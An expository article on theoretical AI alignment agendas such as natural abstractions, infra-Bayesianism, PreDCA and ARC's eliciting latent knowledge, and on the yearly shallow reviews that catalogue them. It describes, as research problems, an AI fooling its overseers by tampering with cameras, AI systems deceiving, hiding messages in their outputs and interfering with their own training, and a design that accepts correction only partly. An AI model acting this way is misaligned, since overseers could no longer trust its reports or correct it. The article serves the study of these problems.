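# Theoretical alignment agendas outside MIRI in reviews of the AI safety field, 2021 to 2025

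## What the field reviews are and which agendas they follow

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of it consists of experiments on trained models. A smaller part is theoretical and mainly produces definitions, theorems and arguments. Researchers sort both kinds into agendas, which are lines of research with shared aims and methods. An agenda may span several people and organisations. Since 2016 a few authors have published reviews of this work, mostly on the forums where much of the research appears.

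Theoretical work is hard to judge by results. A method for detecting lies in a language model can be checked against a test set, but a correct theorem about idealised agents may have no bearing on any system that anyone builds, and it may take years to find out. A yearly review can record who was working on what, when papers came out, which objections other researchers raised and when people moved to other work, but it cannot settle whether a theorem applies to real systems. The record's value as evidence depends on how the reviewers compiled it.

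### The agendas

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano started in 2021, first worked on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when a false report would look better to its overseers. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) explained in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* that this is difficult because a model that learns from human answers may just learn to say what a human would believe.

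ARC's later work is on heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate of a quantity by assuming independence wherever nobody has pointed out a dependence. ARC hopes to use them to predict when an unfamiliar input will make a neural network behave abnormally.

John Wentworth is the main author of the natural abstractions agenda. He conjectures that many different learning systems will converge on the same summaries of the world. If he is right, people could find a concept such as deception inside an AI system and notice when the system uses it.

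Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of aligned agents. It includes infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making in which an agent represents its beliefs as sets of probability distributions and judges each choice by its worst case over the set.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of learned influences on its decisions ("shards"), each active in particular contexts. Its proponents use humans as their model organism and ask which kinds of training would give human-friendly shards substantial influence over an AI system.

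Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) also covers smaller conceptual agendas, most with fewer than five people. Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) is an attempt to write a goal entirely in formal mathematics, so that an AI system can work out its objective without interpreting human concepts. Jan Kulveit's group wants formal models of agents made up of smaller agents. Chris Lakin and others are trying to formalise the boundary between an agent and its environment.

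All of these agendas are usually compared with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), largely because it came first and had the most people. Larsen and Lifland dated its founding to about 2005 and counted eleven research staff, who did mathematical work on the nature of goals, agency and optimisation. ARC had three researchers at the time. MIRI also has practical ties to this work. For example, Leech listed it among Kosoy's funders.

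### From charity comparison to shallow review

The longest-running series came from Larks, a forum author who surveyed AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021 to help donors choose between them. Larks compared each organisation's output with the resources it had used and donated accordingly, while admitting that the comparison was subjective. In one edition Larks called MIRI's work a "long-shot bet" on a specific view of the strategic landscape, and "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right. This was a judgement about where donors should give, and it did not assess individual theorems. Surveying by organisation also makes it hard to cover research that belongs to no organisation, which includes a fair amount of alignment theory.

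Overviews for newcomers appeared alongside the donor surveys. Larsen and Lifland listed several predecessors to their own, including Neel Nanda's overview of the alignment landscape and Evan Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Their document covers two dozen organisations, academic labs and individuals, and took them about 75 hours, or roughly three hours for each. They included their own opinions, warned that they might easily change many of them, and noted that the people whose work they described had not endorsed the descriptions. Larsen wrote about 85% of the text, mostly during a research programme in which Wentworth was his mentor, which may have influenced his opinion of Wentworth's agenda.

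Leech instead wanted to make an index. He complained that the field had no common knowledge of which ideas people had abandoned or renamed, and why. He listed agendas rather than organisations, and included any he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He left out governance and did not search for academic work that its authors do not describe as alignment.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, by technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024), is the second edition. The reviewers collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, reviewed the top hundred by votes and novelty, and searched conferences and preprints for work that never appears there. Their stated inclusion criterion was "vibes". They listed agendas with no public output that year separately, and put work they knew to be inactive in a "graveyard". The graveyard included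 MIRI's agent foundations team, as MIRI had turned to policy. MIRI no longer runs the team's programme, but it has remained the standard comparison for theoretical agendas.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third edition and comes from Arb Research, where Leech works. The team gathered more than 3,000 links, used a language model to filter and pre-sort them, and then went through the results by hand. The review has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research attributed the increase to both growth in the field and a more thorough search, and there is no way to separate the two effects. The team also redrew its categories, which it described as specific to the year. A longer list of papers under a 2025 heading is therefore poor evidence that work on that agenda sped up.

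### How an entry works

Kosoy's entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* is typical. It opens with a one-sentence summary of the agenda, which is to formalise a more realistic agent, work out what it means for that agent to be aligned with people, and derive requirements for training. It then gives a theory of change, the steps by which the research would make AI safer. Here, the theory is that fixing formal epistemology would help avoid deep problems in training. The entry also lists two names, an estimate of three full-time equivalents, four outputs, a set of introductory lectures, one critique (by Dávid Matolcsi) and the funders. The reviewers tagged it with the problems the agenda might help to solve and the difficulty of the world it is meant for.

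The core of the template has stayed the same since 2023, with changes around it:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core fields | summary, theory of change, names, staff estimate, outputs, critiques | same | same |
| Money | funders and total resources | funders and publicly announced funding | funders only |
| Problem and difficulty | none | orthodox problems, target case, broad approach | same |
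| Organisational trust | five criteria, all left unscored | none | none |

The trust criteria came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and included operational security and commitment to the common good. Leech put a question mark next to them in every entry to remind readers how little researchers know about each other. The 2024 team dropped them as clutter.

The staff estimates are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. Leech offered them, together with the funding amounts, as a reasonable proxy for size, because his list does not distinguish a large laboratory from a person working alone. The staff estimates are very coarse for theoretical agendas. In 2024 natural abstractions, shard theory and ARC's work all had the same estimate, "1-10", which would not change if an agenda grew from two people to nine. The funding figures also had problems.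 In 2023 the whole annual budget of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, appeared under two agendas. In 2024 Kosoy's listed funders included ARIA, a British research agency, although according to a footnote ARIA's money was for her work on a different agenda.

The "orthodox problems" are thirteen difficulties from a 2023 list by David "davidad" Dalrymple. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas that might help with each. There are 29 for goals that generalise wrongly to new situations and 26 for a superintelligence that fools its human supervisors. Only three might help with the problem that the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be too wide for meaningful negotiation over values, and two of those are natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. On this scheme, some theoretical agendas address problems that few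 other agendas do.

However, the website presents the thirteen as assumptions or challenges from one particular view of the field, so the scheme is not neutral. One of them is that corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, is "anti-natural", a phrase Larsen and Lifland had also used for one of MIRI's concerns. The 2024 reviewers gave no number for the mainstream practice of training models on human feedback and wrote that this agenda implicitly questions the framing. The list shares the starting assumptions of theoretical agendas, so those agendas will tend to look well targeted.

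The target case comes from a scheme by the researcher Richard Ngo, with the names changed. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, models struggle to deceive without practice, and the frightening capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, deceive on the first attempt, hide messages in their outputs and interfere with their own training. "Pessimistic" covers everything in between. The 2024 team marked ARC's work, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda as worst-case and shard theory as optimistic. The label describes the world in which the researchers aim to be useful and is not evidence that they will succeed.

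### How reliable the entries are

The word "shallow" is accurate, since the reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. In both years they said that they were not specialists in almost any of the work. A commenter on the 2023 edition, who had written assessments of other people's agendas about three times, estimated that each took something like 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly. Leech wrote that nobody, his own team included, had read all of the material, and guessed that more than ten inaccurate claims remained.

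All three editions rely mainly on public information, which probably hurts theory more than experiment, because someone can work on a proof for two years without producing anything to link to. Arb Research conceded that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind that people can already write papers about. ARC's 2023 entry lists its outputs as "Nothing public", followed by a sentence about the framework ARC was trying to develop.

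Counts of outputs can also overstate what an agenda has produced. The six outputs for the learning-theoretic agenda in 2025 include a LessWrong category page on infra-Bayesianism and an introduction to the motivation for the theory. The ten under natural abstractions include a paper on the "Platonic representation hypothesis" by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, none of whom are listed under the agenda. These are sensible things to put in an index, but counting them as results would be misleading. The 2024 team put a similar warning at the top of their review after someone objected that its length would fool people into seeing progress. They replied that activity is not the same as progress and that readers have to consider whether the work helps.

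The critiques field needs the most careful reading. Arb Research described technical critiques as somewhat rare and its own coverage of them as probably poor. All three editions list Matolcsi as the only critic of Kosoy's agenda, so the 2025 edition lists a critique from 2023 or earlier beside papers that came out after it. A commenter said that one link in another agenda's critiques field led to a sympathetic summary. QACI's 2024 entry has "none found", but a reader had reported that the link to an earlier critique was dead and that its author seemed to have deleted it. Shard theory has eight critics in the same edition, which does not show that it is weaker than QACI, since work that few people have noticed rarely attracts rebuttals.

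Researchers whose work is under review contributed to the text. Kosoy commented on the 2024 draft, and Kosoy, Wentworth and Turner helped with the 2025 edition, for which Arb Research asked roughly fifty researchers for a quick check in their own areas. This must have removed many errors, but it also means that some entries are close to self-description. When Alex Altair, who runs a small agent foundations group, objected in 2024 that his target case should be listed as pessimistic and his headcount as two, the reviewers changed both. Leech disclosed that he had worked with Team Shard, the group behind shard theory, whose 2023 outputs he described as "really solid empirical stuff". Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2025 edition, which lists it as a funder of many agendas, including Kosoy's.

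A commenter from AE Studio, a consultancy with an alignment team, pointed out that all three outputs listed in its 2025 entry had invented titles over links to real papers, and that the one listed critique did not exist and had a placeholder link. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible and wondered how many other entries had the same fault. Arb Research has since corrected the titles and removed the critique. It told another reader that its team had written the whole review and had documented where it used language models, which it said included extracting details from pages and final formatting. Nobody has reported a similar fault in the entries for the theoretical agendas, but titles in the 2025 edition are worth checking against the papers.

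In 2024 the reviewers wrote that they do not comment on quality, and an hour per entry would hardly have been enough time to judge it. An agenda's presence on the list is decent evidence that somebody was working on it and, from 2024, that they had published something. The size estimate shows roughly how many people worked on it. A listed critique shows that someone outside the agenda cared enough to reply, which is more a sign of attention than of weakness. Readers would need the papers themselves, and critics who have spent closer to a hundred hours, to judge whether Kosoy's theorems bear on real AI systems or whether ARC's estimates can be made to work.

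## 2020 to 2021: natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism are set out

John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy set out their agendas in forum posts in 2020 and 2021. Both started from the fact that a learning system is much smaller than the world it has to model. Wentworth asked which details such a system would leave out, and whether different systems, including people, would leave out the same ones. Kosoy asked what one could prove about a learner when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world.

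### Finding a concept inside a model

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagined a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything those people do, so in some sense it must contain their values. But using those values as an AI system's objective would also require knowing which patterns of simulated molecules correspond to them. Wentworth called this correspondence the embedding of values in the model, and thought finding it was harder than building a model that predicts well.

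A molecular simulation of a forest contains every tree, but it has no component that a programmer could label "tree". Trained neural networks often do have such a component. Wentworth pointed to networks that had learned only to predict their data, in which a single neuron, a channel or a direction in the activity of a few neurons responded to trees. Similar components appeared across a fair range of architectures and datasets, so they could hardly be a quirk of one network.

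His explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of everything about a tree that matters to things far away from it. The exact positions of its molecules also affect distant things, but noise in the unobserved variables in between drowns out those effects. Let X be the detailed state of a system, Y the state of something far away and f(X) a much shorter summary of X. The summary is a good abstraction if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), which means that someone who has the summary learns nothing more about Y from the details. For instance, a gear contains a huge number of vibrating atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. To be natural, a summary should also stay roughly the same whichever distant Y one picks. Such summaries let a network make long-range predictions without passing vast amounts of data around internally, so Wentworth expected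 training for prediction to produce them.

In 2021 Wentworth split the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far from the system fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regarded the first two as empirical questions. He hoped to prove theorems about convergence but was not sure what those theorems should be.

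Any of the three claims could fail while the others hold. Physical systems might compress well even if some human concepts depend on accidents of human evolution. Early commenters thought this more likely for "justice" than for "tree". People and AI systems might also use different summaries that are both compact and useful, as rival schools within a science do. Alignment needs all three claims to hold, at least for the concepts that matter, because people could not specify a goal using a compact summary that nobody recognises.

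Wentworth proposed a different test for each claim. For abstractability, he would run a detailed simulation of a realistic system and measure whether the information that reaches distant parts has few dimensions. For human-compatibility, he would check whether people recognise the resulting summaries. For convergence, he would train systems in an environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside them. This work needed algorithms that did not yet exist, because the obvious way to calculate what information travels far is to average over every noisy variable in between, which is intractable for realistic systems. His long-term aim was a program that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them down in a standard form.

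### The telephone theorem

The main mathematical result of this period is in Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Wentworth modelled long-range influence in the same way. Physics is local, so a toaster can affect a distant thermometer only through successive layers of air. If M₀ is the state of the toaster and M₁, M₂ and so on are the states of those layers, each state depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it.

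The argument uses mutual information, written I(M₀; Mₙ), which measures in bits how much the nth message reveals about the original:

1. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) is at most I(M₀; Mₙ). This is a standard result, the data processing inequality.
2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero. A finite quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach some limit.
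3. Close to the limit, each further step loses almost nothing. Whatever information is left therefore passes from layer to layer almost perfectly.
4. Perfect transmission requires a quantity that neighbouring layers share exactly. There must be functions fₙ such that fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and this shared quantity carries all the remaining information about M₀.

The fourth step has a short proof. If Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain exactly the same information about M₀, someone who has seen either one learns nothing more about M₀ from the other. So P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for every pair of messages that can occur together. Let fₙ be the function that maps a message to the resulting probability distribution over M₀. That distribution is the same for both layers, so it is the shared quantity.

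Suppose, for example, that the original message, M₀, is two random bits, and every player copies the first bit perfectly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. M₀ contains two bits of information, M₁ has about 1.53 bits about M₀, and M₁₀ has only 1.01. By the tenth player, the second bit matches the original about 55% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. As the chain gets longer, the information about M₀ approaches one bit, and the conserved quantity is the value of the first bit.

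Wentworth's physical example is a box of gas, where the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. The molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their positions and velocities grows until the early details are useless for prediction. Energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay fixed. Predicting the gas much later requires only those quantities, or equivalently temperature, density and pressure, which people already use to describe gases. This is close to the best case for the hypothesis. But physicists already knew the conservation laws, and the theorem gives no general method for finding conserved quantities in an unfamiliar system.

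The conservation only has to be exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, with an independent random error of standard deviation σ in each, and throws the third away. They then do the same with each copy, and so on. No single string preserves the original length, but the average does much better, because the 2ⁿ independent errors at step n largely cancel and add a variance of only σ²/2ⁿ. These additions sum to σ², so even after endlessly many steps the strings together are as informative as one measurement with error σ. Wentworth suspected that every quantity conserved only in the limit is an average of this kind.

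The theorem is relevant mostly to abstractability, and it supports only part of that claim. It describes the information that travels far but does not show that there is little of it. If every player copies every bit perfectly, for example, nothing is lost. The theorem also doesn't include learning systems, so convergence needs a separate argument. One reader thought the mathematics close to tautological. Wentworth valued it largely as a guide for building algorithms, since looking for quantities that neighbouring layers share is much easier than calculating probabilities across a whole system. Wentworth (2023) looked for a better foundation in *The Lightcone Theorem*, and wrote there that the earlier theorem had been his main one for about a year and a half.

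### Pointing an AI system at human values

If the hypothesis is true, a network that predicts people well may already contain a simple representation of what they value. Researchers could look for it with interpretability tools, which examine the inner workings of trained networks, and then make it the target of the part of the system that chooses actions. *Convergence of abstractions*, another research group's account of the idea, warns that this plan is far from sufficient for safe superintelligence.

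Wentworth was working on theory because he thought nobody knew what kind of mathematical object a representation of values would be, so researchers might not recognise one even if they were looking at it. The search for conserved quantities was meant to narrow down the possibilities. AXRP's *15* (2022), a podcast interview with Wentworth, places natural abstractions within a broader plan to understand agency in things as different as *E. coli* bacteria and financial markets.

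Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* described a second route, which doesn't require anyone to find the representation by hand. Developers first train a network purely for prediction and hope that it acquires a simple embedding of human values. They then train another system on human feedback, with access to the first network. Feedback is only a proxy for what people want, and a system that models the feedback process precisely will end up pursuing the proxy. If the feedback is noisy enough, however, the system may score well just by using the first network's model of human values, without modelling the feedback process. Wentworth warned that there might be no data good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal that process.

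He gave about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values, and a 10–20% chance that the second stage would then work. He put the route's overall chance of success at about 10% in the short term. He expected it to fail mainly because people would keep whichever systems seemed to behave well, and so select for looking aligned. He still thought the route compared well with some more elaborate proposals. An AI system with an accurate model of human values could help design its successor without small errors growing in each generation, although nobody would know for sure whether the first system had such a model.

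These numbers are guesses, and Wentworth later gave a different account of what the 70% referred to. The 2020 post applies it to human values, which he treated as a property of people, as a branching pattern is a property of a tree. He later said the 70% had been for the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and that he would now put it at 85% or more. He was less sure whether values themselves are a natural abstraction. This matters for the plan because an AI system could have good concepts of trees and people and still lack a usable representation of what people want for them.

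### Learning when no hypothesis is true

Kosoy was also interested in what a small learner can know about a large world, but she wanted mathematical guarantees about the learner's behaviour. She and Alexander Appel published their theory in August 2020 as a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, wrote the text, and Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems.

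A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability and adjusts the probabilities as data come in. If one of the hypotheses is exactly true (the "realisable" case), theorems show that the learner's predictions converge to the truth. If none is true, there is usually no guarantee. Some results survive when the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy told Daniel Filan (2021), the host of AXRP, that this condition does not hold in realistic cases.

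An AI system acting in the real world cannot have a full description of the world among the hypotheses it can compute with, because the world contains the system itself and perhaps other agents that are more complex still. Kosoy thought that this problem, called non-realisability, stood in the way of solving several others that interested alignment theorists, including how an agent should reason about its own future versions and about other agents that are trying to predict it. MIRI, where Kosoy was a research associate at the time, had also worked on these problems.

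Her standard example is an endless sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the learner could compute. Ideally, the learner would learn the pattern in the even bits without trying to predict the odd ones. A Bayesian learner cannot do this, because each of its hypotheses must assign probabilities to every bit, and updating scores the hypotheses on the whole sequence. A hypothesis that is right about the even bits can then lose to one that is wrong about them but happens to fit the odd bits better, so the learner may never settle on the pattern in the even bits.

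### The worst case over a set

In the simplest version of infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). For a coin, the set is a range of probabilities for heads. The hypothesis that every even bit in a sequence is 0 is the set of all distributions that give this probability 1, with no restriction on the odd bits.

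Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. It can bet on heads, which pays 1 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, or it can take a sure 0.45. At the least favourable point in the range the bet is worth 0.4, so an infra-Bayesian agent takes the sure payment. A Bayesian agent who spreads its belief evenly over the range has a mean of 0.55 and takes the bet. The general rule is to choose the policy π that maximises

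V(π) = the minimum, over all distributions μ in the set, of the expected utility of π under μ.

Both agents' choices are reasonable. If the true chance is 0.42, the Bayesian gives up 0.03 per round by betting, and if it is 0.7, the infra-Bayesian gives up 0.25 by refusing. The infra-Bayesian's caution guarantees that its expected payoff cannot fall below the worst case it calculated, as long as the true chance is in the range. The Bayesian's figure of 0.55 depends on a further assumption about how likely the different values are. Appel and Kosoy call whatever picks the worst distribution "Murphy", but the rule also applies when the world is not hostile, and the agent then does better than its guarantee.

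The rule also favours hedging. A bet on tails has a worst case of 0.3, lower than that of the bet on heads. But an agent that holds half of each bet gets 0.5 however the coin lands, so it prefers this combination to the sure 0.45. The combination is worth more than the 0.35 average of its parts, whereas with a single probability the two values would always be equal. Mathematicians call this property concavity. Kosoy prefers to start from concavity, defining a belief as a concave rule for valuing bets that never values one bet below another if it pays at least as much in every case.

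The agent is still Bayesian between hypotheses. It gives each set a prior probability, finds the worst case within each set and takes the weighted average. With equal weight on the range from 0.4 to 0.7 and on a second range from 0.8 to 0.9, the bet on heads is worth (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. If the truth lies within one of the sets, the agent should eventually learn this and use it.

Decision theorists and economists already used sets of probabilities, under the name of imprecise probability. Kosoy said the main novelty was the connection to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards.

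### Sticking to a plan

An agent that acts over time needs to update its beliefs, and worst-case reasoning makes this awkward. Appel and Kosoy illustrate the difficulty with two environments in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for either.

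Before the flip, the agent's best plan is to say "tails" regardless. This earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.5. If it always named the correct side, it would earn 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin lands heads and the agent updates by forgetting the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The two answers then look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

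To avoid this, the agent has to remember two more things about each environment. One is the initial probability of the current branch, which is 0.5 here. The other is the expected reward from the branch that did not happen, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS if the agent would have said "tails" there.

| Answer after seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
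| "heads", forgetting the tails branch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "tails", forgetting the tails branch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "heads", with the extra terms | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails", with the extra terms | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

With the extra terms, the agent says "tails" as planned. The full theory therefore works with sets of pairs (m, b), where m is like a probability distribution, except that its total can be less than 1 to reflect how likely the branch was, and b is a constant standing for reward elsewhere. The agent maximises the minimum of m(U) + b, where m(U) is the utility U weighted by m. In a second interview, with Filan (2022, in *14*), Kosoy acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in different mathematical language.

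### Regret and predictors

Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, the gap between what it achieves and what it could have achieved if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. In infra-Bayesianism, both values are worst cases over the true set. The regret of a policy π is the highest V any policy can reach, minus V(π). If the bet on heads and the sure 0.45 are the only options, betting has a regret of 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05. In longer problems, the agent does not know at first which set is true, and its regret includes whatever it loses while finding out.

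A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is an agent whose regret on every hypothesis in the class approaches zero as its planning horizon grows. Some classes are not learnable because they contain traps, mistakes that the agent cannot undo. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers these ideas for ordinary reinforcement learning and then generalises them to sets. In March 2021 Kosoy had explicit regret bounds only for some toy settings. Such bounds were a main purpose of the theory, which at that point offered promising definitions but few guarantees.

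Infra-Bayesianism did contribute to decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and another containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Agents who take only the closed box usually get $1 million, yet causal decision theory, a standard account in philosophy, recommends taking both because the choice can no longer affect the contents. Kosoy treats this as another case of non-realisability, since the agent cannot have a complete model of a predictor that simulates the agent.

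Her solution assumes that the game repeats, so that the agent can learn a model of it. In this model, the predictor can make any prediction, but a false one leads to infinite reward, which Appel and Kosoy call Nirvana. The agent never sees evidence against this, because the predictor is never wrong. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it can ignore every outcome in which the prediction is false, which leaves a choice between $1 million for one box and $1,000 for two.

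Kosoy told Filan that she had introduced Nirvana as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found a tidier version, which uses an empty set of distributions to represent a false prediction as impossible. Neither version works for every problem with a predictor. Suppose the closed box is transparent and its contents depend on what the agent would do if it saw the box full. A predictor that wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes will leave the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so nothing reveals the mistake.

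Even interested researchers found the posts hard to read. Adam Shimi, who explained the series in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* in January 2021, described the original as "really dense". Appel and Kosoy have since added a note recommending Gelb's introduction to newcomers, partly because their own notation is obsolete. The difficulty of the posts probably limited how many people could assess the work in its first years.

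### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In late 2021 Kosoy and Appel extended the theory to agents that are part of the physical world. Most models of learning agents, including the 2020 version of infra-Bayesianism, divide the universe into an agent and an environment that exchange actions and observations. The agent's hypotheses then have to predict its observations. The laws of physics alone are not enough for this because they describe things like quantum fields, and a hypothesis also needs a long and messy set of "bridge rules" to get from those to what a particular camera records.

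Kosoy explained the problem with this in her 2022 interview. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI system's camera. The system might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics applies except when every pixel is black, when some constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this, but learners of this type favour hypotheses with short descriptions. From the camera's point of view, "all pixels black" is a very short description, so the system has to take the hypothesis fairly seriously. It also cannot make sense of theories about its own origins, because its hypotheses include nothing that happened before its first observation.

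A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, as a joint infra-Bayesian belief about its physical state and the outputs of programs. The two are connected, since the number on a working computer's screen is the output of the program that the computer runs. Kosoy and Appel use this connection to define which programs a universe is running. If the physical universe would look the same whether a program outputs 0 or 1, there is no reason to think that the program is running anywhere, but if it would look completely different, the program must be running.

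In an intermediate case, the only trace a program could leave might be a digit, 0 or 1, on a screen that is right nine times in ten. The probabilities of seeing 0 and 1 are then 0.9 and 0.1 if the program's output is 0, and 0.1 and 0.9 if it is 1. These two distributions overlap by 0.2, which in the theory is the highest probability that the program is not running. This is because a screen that showed the real output four times in five and a random digit otherwise would also be right nine times in ten. Kosoy and Appel call the general procedure the bridge transform.

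An agent can use it to locate itself if it knows its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with a red room as the input. If the universe would look different depending on whether the program raises its left or right arm, the universe is running the agent in a red room. The number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy defended this by pointing out that no clear boundary separates two servers running the same program from a single server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. The towel is no longer a problem either, because one particular camera's pixels being black is a complicated event to describe from outside.

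The agent's preferences are also about programs. A standard reinforcement learner can only have preferences about its own observations, but a physicalist agent can care about people it never meets, if it treats a person as a computation. However, it cannot distinguish between a thing and a faithful simulation of it. Its preferences must also satisfy the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs is never worse. This is because a finer description of the universe could always reveal more programs running in it, so the agent can never be certain that a program is not running. If it wanted to prevent one from running, the worst case would always be that the program runs anyway. An agent therefore could not prefer that a miserable life had never existed. Kosoy called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework, and said she did not yet have a good understanding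 of it.

The 2021 work establishes properties of the bridge transform but doesn't establish limits on how much an agent would lose while learning. Kosoy thought simple limits would follow. For example, if an agent could find out which universe it was in by running an experiment without losing anything, it should do as well as if it had known from the beginning.

### From physicalism to an alignment proposal

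In 2022 Kosoy used physicalism as the basis for a proposal called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. Wentworth had hoped to find human values among the concepts of a trained network. Kosoy's system would instead identify the people responsible for its existence and infer what they want, using mathematical definitions of "agent" and "utility function". For each hypothesis about the universe, it would take these steps:

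1. Find its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently.
2. Sort them into humans, irrelevant agents such as animals and earlier AI systems, and malign agents. Discard any hypothesis that contains malign ones.
3. Work out the utility functions of the human precursors and act on some combination of them.

The second step guards against an exotic failure in which a hypothetical superintelligence in another universe simulates the AI system. The superintelligence could arrange its simulations so that the system's observations have a simpler explanation inside a simulation than in the real world. The system might then conclude that it is in a simulation and act in the simulator's favour. Under that hypothesis the simulator is one of the system's precursors, so a good classifier would detect it.

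The third step relies on a measure of intelligence from the 2021 work. The measure scores a program against a utility function by the share of randomly drawn policies that do at least as well as the program. If one in 1,024 does, the program scores 10 bits. A program with a high score behaves as though it pursues that utility function, even if it does so far from perfectly, so the measure can be used when the programs are people.

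Kosoy listed several weaknesses in PreDCA. The definition of a precursor might have conceptual gaps, and she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science. Once the system was confident it had identified its users and their utility functions, it would accept correction only as far as those functions required. About a year after the physicalism work came out, she reported little progress on its open problems but still considered PreDCA the most promising route to alignment she knew of.

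## 2021 to 2022: eliciting latent knowledge and the turn to heuristic arguments

ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), starts from a situation close to Wentworth's, in which a trained network contains information that people need but cannot read directly. ARC looked for a training method that would make the network report this information truthfully. Wentworth was relying on networks to represent the world in ways people recognise, while ARC wanted a method that would work even if they didn't. By the end of 2022, this search had led ARC to a problem about mathematical reasoning that can be stated without mentioning AI.

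### A diamond and a camera

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and machines. It is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. One network, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video gets a high rating, and carries it out.

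People cannot follow most of the action sequences, so their ratings depend on the video. They may rate a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, as highly as a plan that stops the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues expected this to fail against a capable enough planner. They also disliked the idea of adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that was supposed to guard it.

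However, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterward. ARC proposed adding a reporter, a second output that reuses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If its answers were reliable, people could reject a bad plan without knowing how the tampering worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

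An obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases in which people are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI system could run the vault, so people could easily spot any tampering. The developers would train the reporter on people's answers in these cases and hope it stayed honest in harder ones.

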